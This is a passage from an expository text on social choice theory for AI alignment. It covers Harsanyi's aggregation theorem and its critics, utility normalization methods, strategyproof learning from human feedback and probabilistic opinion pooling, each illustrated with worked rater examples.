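De Meyer and Mongin's results show how much of the conclusion depends on the exact wording of the Pareto principle.

| Condition on the collective ranking | Weights it guarantees |
|---|---|
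| Equal whenever everyone is indifferent | Any sign, including negative |
| At least as good whenever everyone finds it at least as good | Zero or positive |
| Better whenever everyone prefers it, provided there is a pair of options that everyone ranks the same way | Zero or positive, and not all zero |
| Pareto indifference and strict Pareto together | All positive |

The proviso in the third row excludes cases such as two raters with exactly opposite preferences about tone. These raters never agree that one answer is better, so a rule that ranks answers by length alone can never overrule a unanimous preference. The rule also satisfies strict Pareto, although it ignores both raters.

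A rule can give someone a negative weight even if it respects every unanimous strict preference. For example, one rater might prefer shorter answers and another might be indifferent between all answers, while the collective ranking favours longer ones. The rule then gives the first rater a weight of −1, but it violates no unanimous strict preference because the second rater has no strict preferences. Strict Pareto forbids this because the first rater prefers the shorter answer and the second is indifferent.

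The weights may also not be unique. If two raters have identical utility functions, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produce the same ranking as 0.2 and 0.8.

A developer may be willing to accept small, occasional violations of the Pareto principle. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the violations are no larger than ε, the collective utility function stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum of individual utilities. So a rule far from every weighted sum must violate the Pareto conditions badly somewhere, as long as it satisfies the other axioms.

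### Diamond's fair coin

The best-known objection to the premises came from the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. With equal weights, giving the raters answer A has a value of 1 + 0 = 1, and the coin flip between A and B has the same value, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives the second rater a fair chance.

He objected to the premise that the collective ranking must satisfy the axioms. If A and B are equally good, independence requires every mixture of them to be equally good, so someone who prefers the coin flip to both answers rejects independence. Mongin and Pivato give an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one present and two children would rather draw lots than give it directly to either child. Many people would do the same and wouldn't think themselves irrational.

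A rule can respect the Pareto principle and still favour the coin. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed one in 1992 that adds products and squares of expected utilities to the usual sum. For the two raters, a simple rule of this type is

$$W = U_1 + U_2 + 0.4\,U_1U_2$$

It gives A and B a value of 1 each, the coin flip 1.1 and C about 0.86. It ranks the coin flip above C, as both raters do, and above A, as Diamond does.

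But if the coin lands on A, the model can either give answer A, worth 1, or toss again, worth 1.1. If it compares only these two values, it will toss again every time and never give an answer. To stop, it has to take into account that the second rater has already had a fair chance.

Harsanyi replied to Diamond that a collective decision should meet the same standards of rationality as any other. Sen answered that this begs the question, since the dispute is about what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a lottery before the coin flip in the example had already treated the two raters fairly, because before birth, so to speak, each had an equal chance of being either one. This is hard to accept as an answer to the second rater, who is alive now and has just lost. Mongin and Pivato also cite work by Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that lotteries over who one is needn't follow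 the same rules as lotteries over what happens.

A better reply needs a weaker assumption than independence. Suppose an impartial observer thinks satisfying only the first rater is as good as satisfying only the second. Suppose the observer also accepts *dominance*, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well however the coin lands. If the coin lands on A, flipping it turns out as well as choosing A, and if it lands on B, the result is equally good by impartiality. The observer must then judge the coin flip and A equally good. Mongin and Pivato point out that Diamond's preference therefore conflicts with dominance, which is much harder to give up than independence. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends this approach to derive the maximisation of expected total utility from dominance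 principles.

Diamond's defender can answer that the outcomes are not equally good, because a rater who lost a fair draw has less to complain about than one who never had a chance. That may well be true, but it makes the example consistent with the theorem. If the second rater values having had a chance at 0.1, his expected utility from the coin flip is 0.6, the raters' expected utilities sum to 1.1, and independence holds. The developer then has to ask raters to judge how the model chose its answer as well as the answer itself, which ordinary comparisons don't do.

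People who care about equality can also disagree about what should replace the sum. Adler and Sanchirico compare a policy that is certain to give two people utilities of 3 and 1 with one that flips a fair coin to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. The total is 4 in every case. Someone who wants equal prospects would choose the coin flip, because each person expects 2, while someone who wants equal results would choose the first policy, because it leaves a gap of 2 rather than 4.

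### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Other critics accept the theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare. Utilities derived from a person's choices between lotteries describe how she chooses under risk, but they need not measure how well off she is. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote the economist Amartya Sen's complaint that in Harsanyi's work "there is no independent concept of individual utilities". If Sen is right, the sum of these utilities would not measure total welfare.

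Suppose that welfare has its own scale, and that a woman's utility is the square root of her welfare. She prefers 4 units of welfare for certain (utility 2) to an even chance of 10 or nothing (expected utility 1.58). The gamble has the higher average welfare, 5 units, but she dislikes the risk. In a society of two people like her, a rule that adds utilities ranks 5 units of welfare each (total utility 4.47) above 10 for one and none for the other (3.16), even though total welfare is the same. The rule is then a form of *prioritarianism*, which gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

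The economist John Weymark pointed out that cubing a person's expected utility for each lottery leaves their ranking of the lotteries unchanged. Economists prefer the original numbers for convenience, because with them the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes. With the cubes, the collective function would describe the same ranking but would no longer be a simple weighted sum. Weymark concluded that the weighted-sum form has no ethical significance.

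Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap with a further theorem. They assume an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare and can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the axioms and the Pareto principle. The observer's utility then rises with total welfare. By Harsanyi's theorem, it is also a weighted sum of individual utilities, each of which rises with that person's welfare. If outcomes are varied enough, both can be true only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their own welfare.

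The woman who dislikes risk shows how strong that assumption is. An observer who maximised expected welfare would take the gamble on her behalf, which violates the Pareto principle because she prefers the 4 units. In a society of people like her, there is no extension of the kind Fleurbaey and Mongin need. Their theorem makes Harsanyi's position coherent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks people can reasonably be cautious with their own welfare.

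In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that there was never an independent scale of well-being for Harsanyi to overlook. A cube that is "twice as big" as another might have twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly vague until decision theory offered a precise meaning. On this view, Harsanyi chose a sensible definition and then proved a theorem about it, and the dispute is a minor one about what a word means.

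How convincing this is depends on whether there are other good ways to measure welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several, such as asking how many years in one state of health are worth a year in another. Each makes its own assumptions. Asking about years, for example, assumes that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare in its parts. They agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs an extra premise, but they think the theorem is important even without it because it links attitudes toward risk with attitudes toward inequality. If it is right for people to be cautious with their own welfare, a collective that respects their preferences must also care about how welfare is distributed.

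The objection has less force against a developer who aims to satisfy people's preferences than against one who aims to make them better off. Both face a more basic problem. The scores in a reward model usually don't come from lotteries, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add scores that don't. For example, Bradley-Terry scores can rate replacing a dangerous drug dose with a safe one as the same size of improvement as correcting a spelling mistake, yet nobody would accept an even chance of a dangerous dose to correct a spelling mistake.

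### From extrapolated volition to reward functions

The theorem entered discussions of AI alignment through a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a very powerful AI system should pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. People might still want different things even then, so the proposal needs a rule for combining their wishes.

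Contributors to online forums about AI safety later argued that Harsanyi had supplied the rule for combining preferences. If an AI satisfies the axioms but doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, it will choose the option everybody likes less from some pair of options. They concluded that people who wanted to add a separate term for equality should abandon the idea.

Other contributors replied that the theorem proves only that such a pair exists, and that the AI might never face it. They also questioned the premise of a fixed population with fixed preferences, since a powerful AI could create people or change what they want. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, an essay about ethics in general, also treats the premises that seem uncontroversial as the weakest. Its author is more willing to doubt that there is a definite set of people who count, and that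 the Pareto principle always holds, than to doubt expected utility theory.

Another objection on the forum was that a weighted sum ignores what people could get without the AI. Suppose two groups are fighting over how to use the world's resources, and each has a 30% chance of winning everything. An AI that gave each group a 50% chance would be better for both. But an AI maximising a weighted sum could choose that lottery only if the two groups' prizes counted exactly equally. If one counted even slightly more, the AI would give that group everything, and the other group's chance would fall from 30% to zero. The second group would then have good reason to oppose building the AI. Rejecting the lottery is consistent with the theorem, because the first group prefers the result, but the theorem doesn't account for the second group's ability to refuse to take part.

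*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning. Researchers often train an agent on several objectives by adding their rewards together, with little justification beyond good results. Harsanyi's theorem justifies adding them if the objectives satisfy its axioms. Pitis assumes only Pareto indifference, which allows negative weights, in case someone's preferences are so malicious that the agent should do the opposite of what they want.

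### People who discount the future differently

The justification fails if the objectives discount the future at different rates. A discount factor of 0.9 means a reward counts for 90% as much if it comes a day later. Pitis gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play yields a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work yields 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The two objectives could also belong to two people, such as a married couple who share a household robot.

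| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing forever, which has the lowest value of the four.

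Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights prevents this sort of inconsistency in general. If one principal considers two plans equally good, the other principal's preferences alone determine how the collective ranks them, so the collective must discount the future at the other principal's rate. By the same argument, it must also discount at the first principal's rate, which is possible only if the two rates are the same.

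The solution is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for one more day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent chooses to work. It only needs to store one extra number for each objective. Its reward is *non-Markovian*, meaning it depends on the past as well as on the present situation and action.

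Consistency has a drawback because the more patient objective gradually comes to dominate. After ten days, the weight on play is less than 0.3% of the weight on work. The agent then keeps following the first day's preferences, even if people have changed their minds. Pitis suggests a compromise called *historical discounting*, which mixes some of the current weights back in at every step. In one simulation, people came to value playing every tenth day. An agent that stuck to the original plan scored 3.200 by the first day's standards and never played again. With moderate historical discounting, the agent played once, worked for 14 days and then played every tenth day, and it still scored 3.105 by the same standards.

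This matters for an agent that works for several people over months, and even more for one that serves successive generations, but not much for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

### The beliefs and weights it leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Ana and Ben approve of the moderation filter because they disagree about the odds, and such disagreements can make the theorem's premises contradict one another. Pitis suggests evaluating each person's utilities with the AI system's probabilities, which makes sense if the system is better informed than the people it serves.

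Even when people agree on the probabilities, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from this gap and add further axioms to fill it. Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers could weight the same people differently. For the two raters, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 select the answer in favour of the bypass, while reversing them selects the answer against it, and both choices satisfy every premise of the theorem.

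## Setting a common scale and the weights

Harsanyi's theorem gives each person a weight, but a weight has no meaning until that person's utilities have a unit. Suppose a developer gives two raters weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then multiplies the second rater's utilities by ten. To keep the same collective ranking, the developer must cut the second weight to 0.04. The first rater's weight is now 15 times the second's instead of 1.5 times, although neither rater's preferences have changed.

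People's choices don't provide a common unit for comparing the strength of their preferences. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who prefers coffee to tea, and Bob, who prefers beer to vodka. Their utility functions alone don't make it meaningful to say that her preference is twice as strong as his. A developer who adds up ratings makes such comparisons anyway, even without having thought about how to convert one person's scale to another's.

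### Two scales, two winners

Suppose Ana and Ben judge four chatbot responses, and each person's utilities run from 0 for the response they like least to 1 for the one they like most.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum on the 0-to-1 scale | Sum with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.46 |
| Response 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.35 |
| Response 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.14 |

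Relative utilitarianism adds the 0-to-1 utilities directly and selects response 3. Variance scaling first divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is 0.41 for Ana and 0.48 for Ben. Ana's utilities vary less because she rates three of the four responses at or near 0. Dividing by her smaller standard deviation stretches her scale more than Ben's, so response 1 has the highest total.

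Both rules satisfy *anonymity*, the most obvious fairness requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Anonymity requires that the collective ranking stay the same if Ana and Ben exchange preferences. This rules out favouring Ana because she is Ana, but it doesn't determine how to weigh someone with her preferences against someone with his.

### Axioms for the 0-to-1 scale

Arrow's theorem rules out so many ways of combining preferences partly because of his independence condition, which says that the collective ranking of two options can depend only on how each person ranks those two. In the bypass example, answers A and B each pleased only one rater, while the bland answer C was worth 0.4 to both. C would be an excellent compromise if it were worth 0.95 to each rater, and a terrible one if it were worth 0.05. Each rater ranks the answers in the same order in both cases,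 so Arrow's condition requires the same collective ranking. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) uses an example of this kind to argue that the condition is too strong.

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's axioms, chiefly by letting the collective ranking respond to the strength of preferences. They call an option redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. Their version of independence requires only that the ranking of the other options not depend on what people think of a redundant one. They proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all their axioms. Brandl extends the result to people with different beliefs by averaging their probabilities.

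Peitler and Schlag stay closer to Arrow and give a simpler proof. They distinguish the menu, which contains the options available now, from the larger set of all possible options, and start with five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Rationality | The collective ranking satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms |
| Strong Pareto | Pareto indifference and strict Pareto both hold, as in Harsanyi's theorem |
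| Anonymity | Exchanging preferences between people changes nothing |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | People's preferences about options outside the menu don't affect the ranking of the menu |
| Menu independence | Removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the rest |

No rule satisfies all five. Peitler and Schlag keep the first three and weaken either of the last two, using the concept of a *comparable* option. An option is comparable to a set if, for each person, some lottery over the set is exactly as good as the option. This means that nobody finds the option better than everything in the set, or worse. Every redundant option is comparable, but a comparable option may not be redundant, because the lottery can differ from person to person.

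The weakened form of menu independence says that removing comparable options doesn't change the ranking of those that remain. The weakened form of independence says that preferences about options outside the menu don't matter as long as those options are comparable to the rest. Either change leads to relative utilitarianism. For a set of options B, the collective value of option a is

$$W(a) = \sum_i \frac{U_i(a) - \min_B U_i}{\max_B U_i - \min_B U_i}$$

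and anyone who is indifferent between all the options in B contributes zero. If the developer weakens menu independence, B is the menu. If the developer weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives, B is the set of all possible options. The theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms. This is no obstacle for a language model, which can write any number of responses.

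The example of Ana and Ben illustrates the proof for the menu version. Rationality and strong Pareto already give a weighted sum by Harsanyi's theorem, so the proof only has to determine the weights. Suppose we add a response 5, worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and the menu contains only responses 1 and 5. If the collective ranking puts response 1 at least as high as response 5, then by anonymity it still does after Ana and Ben exchange preferences. The other axioms imply that the names of the responses don't matter in this case either, so we can exchange those too. This restores the original situation, but with response 5 at least as high as response 1, so the two must be tied.

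Adding back responses 2, 3 and 4 doesn't break the tie, because neither person values any of them above 1 or below 0, which makes them comparable. In the weighted sum, response 1 scores Ana's weight and response 5 scores Ben's, so the tie means the weights are equal. Response 5 is also comparable to the other four, so removing it leaves their ranking unchanged.

Besides Harsanyi's axioms and his tacit assumption that people's interests can vary separately, Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, need only one axiom. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. If one lottery is as good for Ana as a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, and another is as good as a 40% chance of her best and a 60% chance of her worst, her preference for the first has a strength of 0.3. Their impartiality axiom applies when two people disagree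 and everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, the collective ranking must treat the options as equal. Ana's gain of 0.3 must therefore cancel Ben's loss of 0.3, which requires equal weights. The axiom comes close to assuming equal weights, but it shows what a supporter of relative utilitarianism has to believe.

### The current menu or all possible options

Whether the scale covers only the options on the menu or the full set can decide which option wins. Peitler and Schlag take an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only x and y, each child gives 1 to the preferred option and 0 to the other, so x wins by 4 to 1. The full set also includes outcomes in which one of the other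 children dies. On that scale, the four children score y almost as high as x, while the fifth scores y higher by nearly the whole range, so y wins easily.

When the menu has only two options, scaling to the menu is always a majority vote, because everyone with a preference contributes a gap of exactly 1. Majority votes can form a cycle, as they did among the 23 raters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that such cycles arise for every method that scales utilities separately within each decision by a statistic such as their range or variance.

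The menu can still be the right basis. Peitler and Schlag recommend it for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve and outcomes that someone would refuse are irrelevant. They recommend the full set for public policy, where a government makes many decisions in turn and should be consistent. A general-purpose chatbot is much more like the public policy case. Scaling each rater's utilities over a wide range of prompts also lets a rater count for much less on a question about punctuation than on one about medicine.

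### Equal variance as equal say

The economist Amartya Sen objected that other scales besides the 0-to-1 scale also treat people symmetrically. One could instead set the worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes this as the standard assumption in much of computational social choice, the part of computer science that studies voting and the division of goods. For Ana and Ben, this scale gives response 1 a total of 0.83 and response 3 a total of 0.61.

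Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look for the scale that gives everyone an equal say. They mainly consider one person weighing moral theories without knowing which is right, but the mathematics is the same. They define "equal say" in two ways. Under reasonable assumptions, the first definition can support equal ranges, equal variances or equal average distances from the median. The second can support equal variances or equal average differences between pairs of options. They tentatively prefer equal variance, the only one that both definitions can support.

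On the 0-to-1 scale, the totals for the four responses have a correlation of 0.38 with Ana's utilities and 0.62 with Ben's, so the collective ranking follows Ben's more closely. Equalizing the variances is attractive because it makes both correlations 0.50.

### How the list of options changes the result

Both scales depend on which responses the developer lists. Suppose the developer adds one that Ana values at 0 and Ben at −1, and that neither prefers to any other response. Ben's utilities now run from −1 to 1, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 halves the gap between his best response and response 1. Response 1 now totals 1.5 and response 3 totals 1.1, so adding a response that nobody would choose has changed the winner.

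*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow pointed out this weakness in 1951. The paper's measure sets the scale using only the Pareto frontier, the options that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. For Ana and Ben, those are responses 1 and 3 and the lotteries between them. The two responses then tie at 1 each, whether or not the response that Ben hates is an option.

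Adding copies of a response can also change the result under variance scaling. If the list contains response 1 twice, Ana's standard deviation rises to 0.46 and Ben's falls to 0.47, which makes response 1 lose to response 3 by 2.18 to 2.36. This is a serious problem for a language model, which can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways. The 0-to-1 scale avoids it, because copies don't change anyone's best or worst option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight sets of options by how likely they are to come up, and a developer could similarly weight responses by the probability that the starting model writes them. The result would then depend on what the starting model tends to write, but nobody could change it by adding copies to the list.

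### Utilities that share a unit

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) ask when it makes sense to treat several people's utilities as amounts of the same thing. Money is the simplest case. If an extra dollar always raises a person's utility by 1, whoever they are and whatever else they have, then a utility gain of 5 is worth five dollars to each of them.

They generalise this to any family of changes φ_t that turns an outcome x into "x plus t units". Adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same effect as adding 5. The family is a common unit if, for every person i,

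$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t$$

wherever the change is feasible. For smooth utilities that meet a mild regularity condition, a common unit exists exactly when there is, at every outcome, some small change that raises everyone's utility at the same rate. Two raters with directly opposed preferences fail this test, because nothing pleases both. Where a common unit does exist, Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner must add up the utilities if the ranking respects strong Pareto and anonymity, uses nothing except differences measured in that unit, and compares two outcomes only by their utilities.

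Ana and Ben pass the test in more than one way, and the winning response depends on which change is used as the unit. Both gain when all the probability moves from response 2 to response 3, which is worth 0.1 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Treating that change as one unit for each of them multiplies Ana's utilities by ten and leaves Ben's unchanged, so response 1 beats response 3 by a total of 10 to 2. Both also gain when all the probability moves from response 2 to an even mixture of responses 1 and 3, which is worth 0.55 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. With that change as the unit, response 3 beats response 1 by 2.18 to 1.82.

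Caradonna and Raines show that three well-known rules differ only in their choice of unit. They consider lotteries over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes.

| One unit is | Adding the utilities gives |
|---|---|
| A fixed shift of probability that everyone likes | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the shift |
| A fixed shift of probability from the worst prize to the best | Relative utilitarianism |
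| A fixed percentage increase in everyone's gain over the worst prize | The Nash product |

If people's preferences are varied enough, these rules and mixtures of them are the only possibilities. This partly answers Weymark's complaint about cubed utilities, because the cubes would have no common unit. The result doesn't determine which unit to choose, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel. Raters rarely agree on the best and worst responses, so the link between the 0-to-1 scale and a common unit is weaker for them than for people who all want more money.

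### The Nash product

The *Nash product* multiplies people's gains over a baseline instead of adding them. With response 2 as the baseline, response 1 scores 1 × 0 = 0, response 3 scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and response 4 scores 0.09. A lottery with a 44% chance of response 1 and a 56% chance of response 3 scores highest. It gives Ana an expected utility of 0.50 and Ben 0.56, for a product of 0.28.

The choice of unit doesn't affect the rule's ranking, because if Ben multiplied all his numbers by ten, every product would be ten times larger. The rule does need a zero point, and the choice of baseline is as contentious as the choice of unit. It works best where there is a natural fallback. For the two groups fighting over the world's resources, the fallback is the 30% chance of winning that each already had. With that as the baseline, the Nash product gives each group a 50% chance.

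The Nash product doesn't meet Harsanyi's rationality requirement. Peitler and Schlag point out that it can rank a coin flip above both of the flip's possible results, as Diamond did, which violates independence.

### People who care more

The most serious objection to the 0-to-1 scale and variance scaling is that both erase real differences in how much people care. Suppose an answer about drug interactions could save one user's life, while another user minds only whether it contains bullet points. If each user's best and worst outcomes differ only in that respect, the two preferences count equally. Both scales also have the odd result that a rater who finds all responses equally good has no weight, while one who finds the best response very slightly better than the worst has as much weight as anyone.

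Karni and Weymark accept that their approach treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that this assumption rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". The principle resembles one person, one vote, which gives equal influence to people even though some may care much more than others about an election.

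Peitler and Schlag give an example in which this looks like an advantage. A company sells a product to students for $20 and to adults for $35. If the government required a single price, the company would choose $30. Adults would gain $18,750 and students would lose $7,500, so the usual economic measure favours the single price. On a scale from 0 (no benefit) to 1 (the benefit of buying at cost), students would fall from 0.25 to 0.06 and adults would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. With equal numbers of each, relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices. This is a sensible correction if adults will pay more only because they are richer, but a mistake if they need the product more.

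Scaling over many prompts reduces the problem, because a rater who cares only about bullet points on one prompt may care about something more important on another. It doesn't help when a person has little at stake in anything the system does. A developer who has good evidence that stakes are unequal, for example from knowing who would take the drug, should set the weights directly.

### Raters who exaggerate

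A common scale also limits what people can gain by exaggerating, since Ben no longer benefits from multiplying all his numbers by ten. But he can still misreport how much he values one response relative to another. If Ben reports honestly, variance scaling picks response 1, which he dislikes. If he claims that response 4 is worth 0 to him instead of 0.9, his standard deviation falls, his preference for response 3 counts for more, and response 3 wins by 2.56 to 2.46. Ana can also manipulate the result on the 0-to-1 scale by claiming that response 3 is worthless to her, which turns its narrow win over response 1 into a tie. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about the same scaling problem, states that no scaling method is immune to lying if it respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator.

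A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study whether training on comparisons can have this property. They describe each response by a list of features, and each rater by how much that rater likes each feature. A dishonest rater answers every comparison as someone with different tastes would.

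In one example, response A has half a unit of each of two features, and response B has three quarters of a unit of the first feature and none of the second. One rater cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both are honest, A wins with a total utility of 1 against 0.75. But the first rater can pretend to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first. A's reported total then falls to 0.5, B wins, and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. The same trick works against a training method that maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can destroy almost all the available welfare by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

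Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, one that never rewards raters for lying, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters. The proof uses a theorem, published separately by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite in the 1970s, that if three or more options can win, the only deterministic voting rule that never rewards lying is a dictatorship. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all of them share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. The second choice has a total of 99, but a dictator, even one chosen at random, would pick their own favourite, with a total of about 1.

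### A median of tastes

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate protection under stronger assumptions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's tastes separately from that rater's comparisons. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.)
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median taste across raters, allowing for every combination of values within the margins.
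4. Score each possible policy by the lowest value it has under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most

$$C\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater and C is a constant. κ is small if the rater's comparisons cover everything the trained model might do. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

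The bound on lost welfare has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/k), ignoring a logarithm, so it shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows. The second is proportional to k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and it arises because errors in individual estimates can shift the median. Doubling the number of raters without increasing the second part takes about four times as many comparisons per rater, or eight times as many in total. The LM Arena dataset has fewer than three votes per user, so the method would need very different data collection.

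The method also assumes that utilities are linear in the features and that the model can produce every combination of feature levels within fixed limits. The second assumption is doubtful for text, since a response can hardly be very short and very thorough at once, but it lets the algorithm treat each feature separately. If the estimates are perfect, the trained model's responses have as much as possible of every feature that most raters like and as little as possible of every feature that most raters dislike, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Raters who lie about whether they like a feature can only help the other side, and exaggerating has no effect.

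A majority vote ignores how much people care, which undermines the claim that the policy approaches the best possible welfare as the number of raters grows. Suppose 70% of raters dislike a feature with a strength of 1 and 30% like it with a strength of 3. Among 100 raters, including the feature adds 90 to total welfare and subtracts 70, so the policy should include it. But the median taste is −1, so the algorithm removes it, and adding more raters in the same proportions won't change that. The proof relies on the median approaching the average as raters are added, which happens when tastes are spread symmetrically but not when they are lopsided, as they are here.

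*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that deliberately ignores the strength of preferences. It settles each query by a vote, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating, and the paper proves that this is strategyproof when utilities are linear in the features. One version, *random dictatorship*, answers each query as a randomly chosen rater would. A single model can reproduce its average effects, at least approximately, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each rater. In theory the welfare loss has no limit, because a few people may care intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes. Such cases didn't arise in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, where the method lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare.

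By the same analysis, ordinary reward training on pooled comparisons is also strategyproof if raters always pick the response they prefer and the model reproduces the split in their votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues manipulate a different kind of method, which estimates each rater's tastes separately and then combines them. So the detailed questions that reveal how much people care also give them a reason to exaggerate. The risk is small with paid contractors who have no stake in the answers, and much greater when a developer invites the public to shape how a model discusses abortion or immigration.

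## Combining probabilities

Two people with different utilities may both be right, because each wants something different. But some questions that developers ask raters have a right answer. Suppose two raters, Elif and Frank, read a chatbot's advice about combining two medicines and estimate the chance that following it would put a patient in hospital. Elif says 90% and Frank says 50%. The question needs to be this concrete. If the developer asked only whether the advice was "harmful", the raters might mean different things by the word, and a disagreement about values would look like one about facts.

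### Three opinion pools

An opinion pool turns several people's probabilities into one. The *linear pool* takes a weighted average. For any event A,

$$P(A) = w_1P_1(A) + \dots + w_nP_n(A)$$

where the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. With equal weights, Elif and Frank's pooled probability is 70%.

The *geometric pool* works on complete descriptions of how things might turn out, called states. It multiplies weighted powers of each state's probabilities, then uses a constant c to make the results add up to 1:

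$$P(s) = c\,P_1(s)^{w_1} \cdots P_n(s)^{w_n}$$

With only two states, the calculation is easier to follow in odds. Elif's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and Frank's 50% is 1 to 1. The geometric mean of 9 and 1 is 3, so the pool gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that for yes-or-no questions, this method is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

The *multiplicative pool* multiplies the probabilities themselves, along with a correction P₀ that the developer fixes in advance:

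$$P(s) = c\,P_0(s)\,P_1(s) \cdots P_n(s)$$

If P₀ treats both states alike, the odds simply multiply to 9 to 1, or 90%.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare the three by the conditions they meet, leaving aside pools that just copy one person.

| | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result for an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |
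| Keeps unanimous probabilities | Yes | Only if people agree about every state | No |
| Gives the same result whether everyone learns a fact before pooling or the pool learns it afterwards | No | Yes | No |
| Gives the same result whether one person learns a fact before pooling or the pool learns it afterwards | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps every judgement that two events are independent | No | No | No |

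### Pooling one event at a time

The mathematicians János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately the statistician Kevin McConway, proved in the early 1980s that only the linear pool meets the first two conditions when there are three or more states. Because of the first condition, a developer can pool answers to one question without asking any others, and nobody can change the pooled probability of one harm by adding another to the list.

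It also prevents the developer from trusting different raters on different events. Suppose a pharmacist gives a 60% chance of a bad interaction, 10% of an overdose and 30% of no harm, while a nurse gives 10%, 60% and 30%. If the developer uses the pharmacist's figure for interactions, the nurse's for overdoses and their shared figure for no harm, the probabilities add up to 150%.

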